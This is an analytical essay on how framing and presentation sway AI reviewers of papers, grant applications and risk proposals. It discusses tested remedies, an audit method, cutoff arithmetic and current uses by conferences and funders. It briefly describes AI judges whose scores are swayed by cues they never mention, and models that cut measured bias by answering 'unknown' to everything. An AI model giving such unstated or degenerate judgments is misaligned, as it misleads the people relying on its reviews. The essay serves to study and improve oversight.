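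Zubeldia and colleagues also had the reviewers read clean copies of the papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of complaints were clearly false. The false-alarm rate in the hospital example is a different measure, the share of sound proposals that draw an objection. A reviewer can keep its share of false complaints low by making few complaints. On the machine-learning papers, 3.5% of Gemini's complaints were false with the short prompt, the lowest share of any system, but it missed 89% of the planted errors.

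## Tested remedies and their limits in AI-assisted oversight

After showing that gain and loss wording changes models' advice, Zhang and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the effect. One is canonicalization, which rewrites each probability into a standard form that states both the favorable and unfavorable outcomes. The other keeps the author's wording but instructs the model to work out both probabilities and base its advice on them and the facts of the case, not on positive or negative phrasing.

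Three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) answered each prompt three times, for 32 scenarios at four chances of success:

| Remedy | Category changes | Rise in risk score under loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.20% | 0.363 |
| Instruction | 22.83% | 0.154 |
| Canonicalization | 6.68% | −0.010 |

The repeat baseline was 7.12%. The instruction therefore removed about two fifths of the disagreement above that baseline, and canonicalization removed all of it.

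### Why rewriting beats an instruction

Canonicalization rewrites the gain and loss versions of the startup scenario as the same sentence, which states the 60% chance of a positive outcome and then the 40% chance of not getting one. The rest of the two prompts already matched, so the model received the same text twice, and only randomness could make its answers differ. The 6.68% figure is therefore in effect a second measurement of the repeat baseline, and the risk shift had to be close to zero.

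If the rewriting step *c* turns two versions of a proposal, *x* and *x′*, into the same text, so that *c*(*x*) = *c*(*x′*), then E[*r*(*c*(*x*))] = E[*r*(*c*(*x′*))] for any reviewer *r*, even one easily swayed by wording. The rewriting removed the difference in framing before the models saw the proposals, without making the models better at handling frames.

Even with the instruction, the model reads two different texts and has to correct for the framing on its own. The answer format may have made this harder. The prompt asked for the recommendation first and a brief explanation last, so a conversational model such as GPT-4o-mini could not write down the two probabilities before answering. An instruction to state them first might work better, but such instructions have had mixed results. When Kapetanovic and colleagues warned a model to disregard an earlier judgment, the warning worked on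 marketing messages but failed on a summary.

For the hospital software, "97% ran without fault" and "3% had a fault" would both become "97% of trials ran without fault, and 3% had a fault". This is easy when a prompt contains a single probability in a known place, as each of Zhang and colleagues' prompts did. But a real proposal may have dozens, spread over prose, tables and charts, and a person or a program has to find each one and work out the other outcome.

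Mistakes in the rewriting change the facts. If 97% of trials ran without fault, 2% had a minor fault and 1% had a serious one, a two-part sentence would merge the minor faults with the serious ones. If 60% of patients improved, the other 40% may include some who stayed the same and some who got worse. The 6.68% result for canonicalization applies when the rewriting is perfect, and I would expect a worse result on long documents.

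Consistent answers can still be wrong, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Their standard sentence always puts the favorable outcome first. If models give more weight to whatever comes first, that order could make every proposal look slightly safer, and comparing the two original wordings would not reveal it.

### Emphasis, omission and order

Canonicalization would leave most of the difference between the two hospital proposals in place. Version A would still describe the failures in an appendix, and Version B would still open with a table of them. Canonicalization also wouldn't change the color of a red warning or tone down a frightening story about one failure. If the company wrote only that faults are "rare", there would be no number to rewrite.

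Canonicalization also can't supply information the author left out. Subtraction turns 97% into 3%, but it can't recover the number of trials, the harm each fault caused or a test the company never reported. Requiring every company to give these facts in the same order on an application form would address more of the problem. This would still depend on honest answers, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test such a form.

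Replacing an independent auditor's words with the standard sentence can also discard useful information, because the auditor's choice of words may reveal something about the software. Little is lost when the applicant wrote the text.

Reading section by section is the closest thing to a tested remedy for the effects of order and position. It helped the reviewer find more planted faults in Thorne and colleagues' grant applications, but it also made the reviewer harsher.

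### Asking the model to consider the other wording

In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) instead have the model do the reframing. It answers the question as written, restates the question in the opposite frame, writes itself a short guideline for treating both versions fairly, and then revises its first answer. This takes four calls to the model per question.

The DeFrame tests covered social stereotypes, not risk. For example, a model might respond differently to "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men". These statements are less strictly equivalent than 97% and 3%, since a person can be both rational and emotional. On BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, DeFrame cut the gap between positive and negative framings by an average of 92% across eight small open models.

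That figure probably overstates how much DeFrame would help with risk scores. The BBQ questions in the test leave out the information needed to answer them, so "unknown" is always correct. A model that always answered "unknown" would show no bias under either framing, and so no gap between them. DeFrame also cut the bias score by 93%, as one would expect if the models had mostly learned to answer "unknown". An AI reviewer could close the gap the same way by calling every proposal "uncertain", but its reviews would then be useless for telling risky proposals from safe ones.

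Considering the opposite wording also contributed less than the method's name suggests. On a set of prompts that invite harmful answers, the gap for Llama 3.1 8B started at 3.08 percentage points. It fell to 2.44 when the model only revised its answer, to 1.92 when it also wrote a guideline, and to 1.67 when it considered the opposite wording as well. Lim and colleagues argue that only the full method worked consistently. Considering the opposite wording did help more on some BBQ categories.

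Unlike canonicalization, DeFrame can be applied to claims that contain no numbers. A model could restate "a proven system with few problems" in the opposite framing, which no arithmetic rule can do. But DeFrame doesn't guarantee the same judgment for both versions of a proposal, because the model still gives each version a different first answer and revises from there.

### An audit with past proposals

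An organization doesn't have to wait for researchers to find out whether presentation sways its own AI reviewer. It can test the reviewer on proposals it has already decided:

1. Take about 100 past proposals, including some near the line between approval and rejection. Check that the organization has the right to give them to the model.
2. Make a second version of each that changes one thing, such as a success rate rewritten as a failure rate. Have someone who does not know the purpose of the test confirm that both versions report the same facts.
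3. Run both versions through the complete system, with the same file converter, prompt, rubric and model that the organization uses for real decisions. Save the text that the model received.
4. Read each version at least three times, in separate sessions, so that the model never sees both.
5. Calculate the signed shift and the rate of changed verdicts, and compare them with the repeats.
6. Add some proposals with a planted fault, to check that the reviewer responds when the substance changes.

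To illustrate the comparison in step 5, suppose the reviewer answers yes, yes and uncertain to one version of a proposal, and uncertain, uncertain and no to the other. Within each version, two of the three pairs of answers differ, so the repeat baseline is 67%. Across versions, seven of the nine pairs differ, or 78%. The excess is only 11 points, but comparing a single reading of each version would probably have suggested a clear effect of wording.

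One hundred proposals are enough to detect a shift as large as the one Zhang and colleagues measured. If repeated scores for the same text have a standard deviation of 0.7, three readings of each version give the average shift a standard error of 0.7 × √(2/300), or about 0.06 points, and a 95% margin of about ±0.11 points. The real margin would be somewhat wider because some proposals respond to wording more than others. Zhang and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole scenarios, with all of their answers, instead of treating every answer as independent.

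Biswas and colleagues report that AAAI's 2026 reviews cost less than $1 per paper, so 600 readings at that price would cost under $600. A system that returns only comments needs a different measure, such as the number of serious weaknesses it raises.

Running the complete system matters because its parts can affect one another. In AAAI's 2026 system, each stage received the results of all earlier stages, and the stage that judged presentation came before the one that judged correctness. A complaint about messy tables could therefore have influenced the later search for errors. An auditor could move the presentation stage to the end and see whether the comments on correctness change.

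Several funders are already running experiments that could include such a test. UKRI, the UK's national research funder, plans to compare AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. In *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant*, the Open University announced a project to test AI as a triage tool, a third reviewer, a meta-reviewer and a set of specialist agents, using both funded and unfunded applications. In Spain, Innovation Growth Lab's *Neotec shadow experiment* runs AI-assisted assessment alongside a real program for technology companies, without affecting who gets money.

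Agreement with past decisions is a poor test for presentation effects. If human reviewers favored polished applications and the AI reviewer does too, their shared bias will raise agreement. Having the AI also review a second version of each application, with the same content but different formatting, would show whether formatting affects its judgments and would take little extra work.

### Where AI reviewers work now

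Official uses of AI review mostly leave the decision to people, but they often see the AI's output before they decide. For its 2027 conference, AAAI gives each paper in the main track one AI review and two human reviews. The AI review has no rating, reviewers see it only after they submit their own reviews, and humans alone decide. Senior committee members can also read AI summaries of the reviewers' discussion.

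An AI review can change how people judge a paper even when it gives no score. During the review process for the 2026 conference, Biswas and colleagues surveyed authors and committee members. Of the committee members who answered, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. Respondents chose to take part, and people don't always notice what influenced them.

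Some reviewers also use AI without permission. ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, let authors choose whether their reviewers could use language models. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that the organizers found that about 1% of all reviews broke a ban the reviewers had accepted, and rejected 497 papers as a result. The QIP conference's *Policy for AI in Reviewing* allows reviewers to use AI if they disclose it, check it and take responsibility for every score.

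Large public funders have stricter rules for grant review. *Apply Responsibly* (2025), from the US National Institutes of Health, reminds applicants that the agency prohibits peer reviewers from using AI for their critiques. UK Research and Innovation's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* lets assessors use generative AI only to refine their language, and they may not enter any part of the application.

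The "la Caixa" Foundation uses algorithms to screen out weak proposals early. Impact Europe explains that all three algorithms must flag a proposal before it goes to two human reviewers, and that a doubt from either reviewer returns it to the competition. Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* reports that in one round the algorithms flagged 122 of 714 applications, and the human reviewers restored 46 of them, or 38%. The human check clearly changes outcomes, but the figures don't show whether presentation contributed to the algorithms' 46 mistakes.

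Stanford Impact Labs, which funds social science research, had AI agents rank proposals through more than a thousand head-to-head comparisons. *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* reports that, in a test on more than 200 past applications, the AI was as good as the funder's generalist reviewers at identifying the projects that were eventually funded. People still review every proposal, but in the current round the AI reports informed decisions about marginal ones. The funder also found signs that the AI might favor certain fields or methods, and acknowledges that such a bias is hard to distinguish from better judgment.

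The clearest case for regulatory filings is Elsa, a generative AI tool that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched in 2025 for staff ranging from scientific reviewers to investigators. RAPS (2025), a regulatory professional society's news service, reports that Elsa displays a notice that it is not a "decision maker" and that human experts must make all regulatory decisions. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) reports that changes in the agency's leadership had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain by July 2026.

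Some AI reviewers assess the actions that AI agents plan to take. A search for official accounts of these reviewers found none that explains when a person makes the final decision. This gap matters because an agent may propose far more actions in a day than a person could check, which would tempt an organization to let the AI reviewer decide which actions a person sees.

### What a small shift does at a cutoff

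Suppose an organization has an AI reviewer score every proposal for risk from 1 to 5 and sends only those above 3.5 to a person. Suppose also that the scores follow a normal curve with a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The mean, the spread and the cutoff are assumptions, chosen to make the calculation concrete. The share sent to a person is

1 − Φ((3.5 − 3.0) / 0.8) = 1 − Φ(0.625) ≈ 27%,

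where Φ gives the share of a normal curve that lies below a value.

Loss wording raised risk scores by an average of 0.285 across all seven of Zhang and colleagues' models. If every proposal used loss wording and its score rose by that amount, the mean score would be 3.285, and the share of proposals sent to a person would be 1 − Φ(0.215 / 0.8), or about 39%. In a pool of 1,000 proposals, about 128 more would go to a person, although none of the projects would be more dangerous.

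The same calculation shows what the remedies are worth, using the three models on which Zhang and colleagues tested them:

| Condition | Shift | Share sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| No loss wording | 0 | 27% |
| Loss wording, no remedy | 0.363 | 43% |
| Loss wording, with the instruction | 0.154 | 33% |
| Loss wording, with canonicalization | −0.010 | 26% |

The effect would probably be smaller for the hospital software. At an 80% chance of success, the highest in the study, the shift was only 0.109 points, which gives 31%.

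A narrower spread of scores makes the problem worse. With a standard deviation of 0.3, about what Thelwall and colleagues found for their best model's averaged scores on grant applications, a shift of 0.285 would raise the share from 5% to 24%. With the original spread, raising the cutoff to 4.5 would make the change smaller in absolute terms but larger in relative terms, with the share going from 3% to about 6%. The consultancy Technopolis Group notes that the decisive choices in competitive funding often fall in the middle of the distribution, where many proposals have similar scores.

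When people review only the proposals above a risk cutoff, nobody looks at a dangerous proposal that the AI reviewer scores too low, whereas a person who spends time on one scored too high can correct the mistake. La Caixa's screen is safer because a person checks every proposal that the algorithms flag for rejection, and the rest go to expert reviewers. An organization that uses a risk cutoff could get some of that protection by also sending people a random sample of the proposals below it.

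A human check also loses value if the person adopts the AI's score. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) calls for trials that measure this anchoring, and suggests starting with AI checks of reviews people have already written. AAAI requires reviewers to submit their own review before seeing the AI's, which protects them from anchoring but doesn't protect the senior members who read everything before deciding.

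### Why repeated readings don't help

Running an AI reviewer many times and averaging its scores reduces random variation but doesn't remove a consistent shift caused by the proposal's presentation. If each score is the sum of a fair score *s*, a shift *b* from the presentation and a random error, the average of *n* scores approaches *s* + *b* as *n* grows, with the random error shrinking by a factor of √*n*.

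For a proposal near the cutoff, averaging can even increase the effect of wording on the outcome. Take a proposal with an average score of 3.3 under one wording and 3.585 under the other, and let single scores have a standard deviation of 0.7. The chance that the score exceeds 3.5 is then:

| Readings averaged | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 55% |
| 25 | 8% | 73% |

The wording changes the chance by only 16 percentage points with one reading, because luck has so much influence, but by 65 points with 25 readings, when most of the luck averages out.

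Using several different models helps only if their biases differ. In Zhang and colleagues' study, loss wording raised the average risk score of each of the seven models, so a panel of all seven would still score risk 0.285 higher. The increase ranged from 0.069 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.729 for GPT-4o-mini, so choosing a less sensitive model would reduce the bias more than adding votes.

### Why reading the reviews may not reveal the bias

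People who oversee an AI reviewer usually see its written comments. But AI judges often favor answers with certain labels without mentioning the labels. A proposal's presentation could likewise sway an AI reviewer without the reviewer mentioning it, even if every statement in its review were true.

In AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), the organizers answered a question about bias by promising that senior committee members would inspect the AI reviews and flag statements that indicate bias. Inspecting reviews one at a time can catch an offensive remark, but it can't catch a score or a list of weaknesses that would have been different for another version of the same paper, because the inspector has only one version.

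AAAI's 2026 system also saved logs and intermediate reports from every stage. These are more useful to an auditor than the final comments. The auditor can use them to check what text reached the model and, if someone has also run a reformatted version of the paper, to find the stage where the two reviews began to diverge.

### Authors who learn from the reviewer

Authors change their work in response to AI reviews, even when those reviews play no part in the decision. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) concludes this from trials where AI gave feedback directly to authors. At AAAI, authors whose papers fail the first phase can see the AI review immediately, and many will submit a revised version elsewhere. In Biswas and colleagues' survey, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.54 points higher than the human ones, on a five-point scale, for suggesting improvements to presentation.

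Much of this is good, because a clearer paper is easier to check and an author who moves a buried failure to page one helps readers. But authors may also pick up habits that the reviewer favors and that don't inform readers. This can happen without dishonesty, since each author fixes what the reviewer last criticized, and over several rounds the proposals grow more alike.

Grant applications show early signs of convergence, though from a different but related cause. Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* reports that James Wilsdon and a colleague analyzed data from 12 funders and found that applications rose by 57% between the launch of ChatGPT and the end of 2025. The pair warn of "quality compression" and "convergence". They blame AI tools that write applications, not feedback from AI reviewers, so their data don't show that authors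 are drifting toward one reviewer's taste.

Such a drift would change the effect of a cutoff without changing its value. Suppose the organization set its cutoff of 3.5 when half of all proposals stated failure rates and half stated success rates, and every author later switched to success rates. With a gap of 0.285 between the two wordings, the average score would fall by about 0.14, and the share of proposals sent to a person would drop from 27% to 21%. Staff might conclude that proposals had become safer. Canonicalization would prevent this drift, and regular audits of recent proposals would help detect others.

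### Is an AI reviewer's bias easier to correct?

Human reviewers are a low standard to beat. Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues argue in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* that AI assistance should be judged against peer review as it is, not an ideal version. They cite an average agreement between journal reviewers of about 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one experiment they describe, reviewers found an average of two of eight planted weaknesses, and 16% found none. Presentation also sways human reviewers, who rated the same scientific content lower when the English seemed non-native.

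According to Porsdam Mann and colleagues, programs that trained human reviewers to find more errors produced small gains that had disappeared by a six-month follow-up. An organization that finds a bias in its AI reviewer can change the prompt, the converter or the model, and the change applies to every later review. It can also rerun the audit the same day.

An AI reviewer is also much easier to test than a human one. A person who has read Version A of the hospital proposal can't read Version B as if for the first time, so experiments on people need separate groups and can measure only the average effect. An AI reviewer can read both versions fresh, as often as the auditor likes, so the auditor can measure the effect on a single proposal.

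It is better to correct the bias by changing what the model reads than by adjusting its score. Loss wording added 0.285 points on average, but the rise was about five times as large at a 20% chance of success as at 80%. Subtracting 0.285 from every proposal that uses loss wording would therefore correct some scores too little and others too much.

The strongest counterargument is that using one AI reviewer at scale repeats its biases, whereas human reviewers have different tastes, so some of their biases cancel out. At AAAI in 2026, a single system reviewed all 22,977 papers. Any bias it had would have pushed every affected paper in the same direction, and a second review by the same system would not have offset it.

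I think the case for AI reviewers holds for biases that an organization has thought to test for. An audit of success and failure rates will not reveal a bias toward proposals with more tables. A test result also applies only to the model, prompt and converter tested, so a supplier's update can bring back a bias that the organization had removed.
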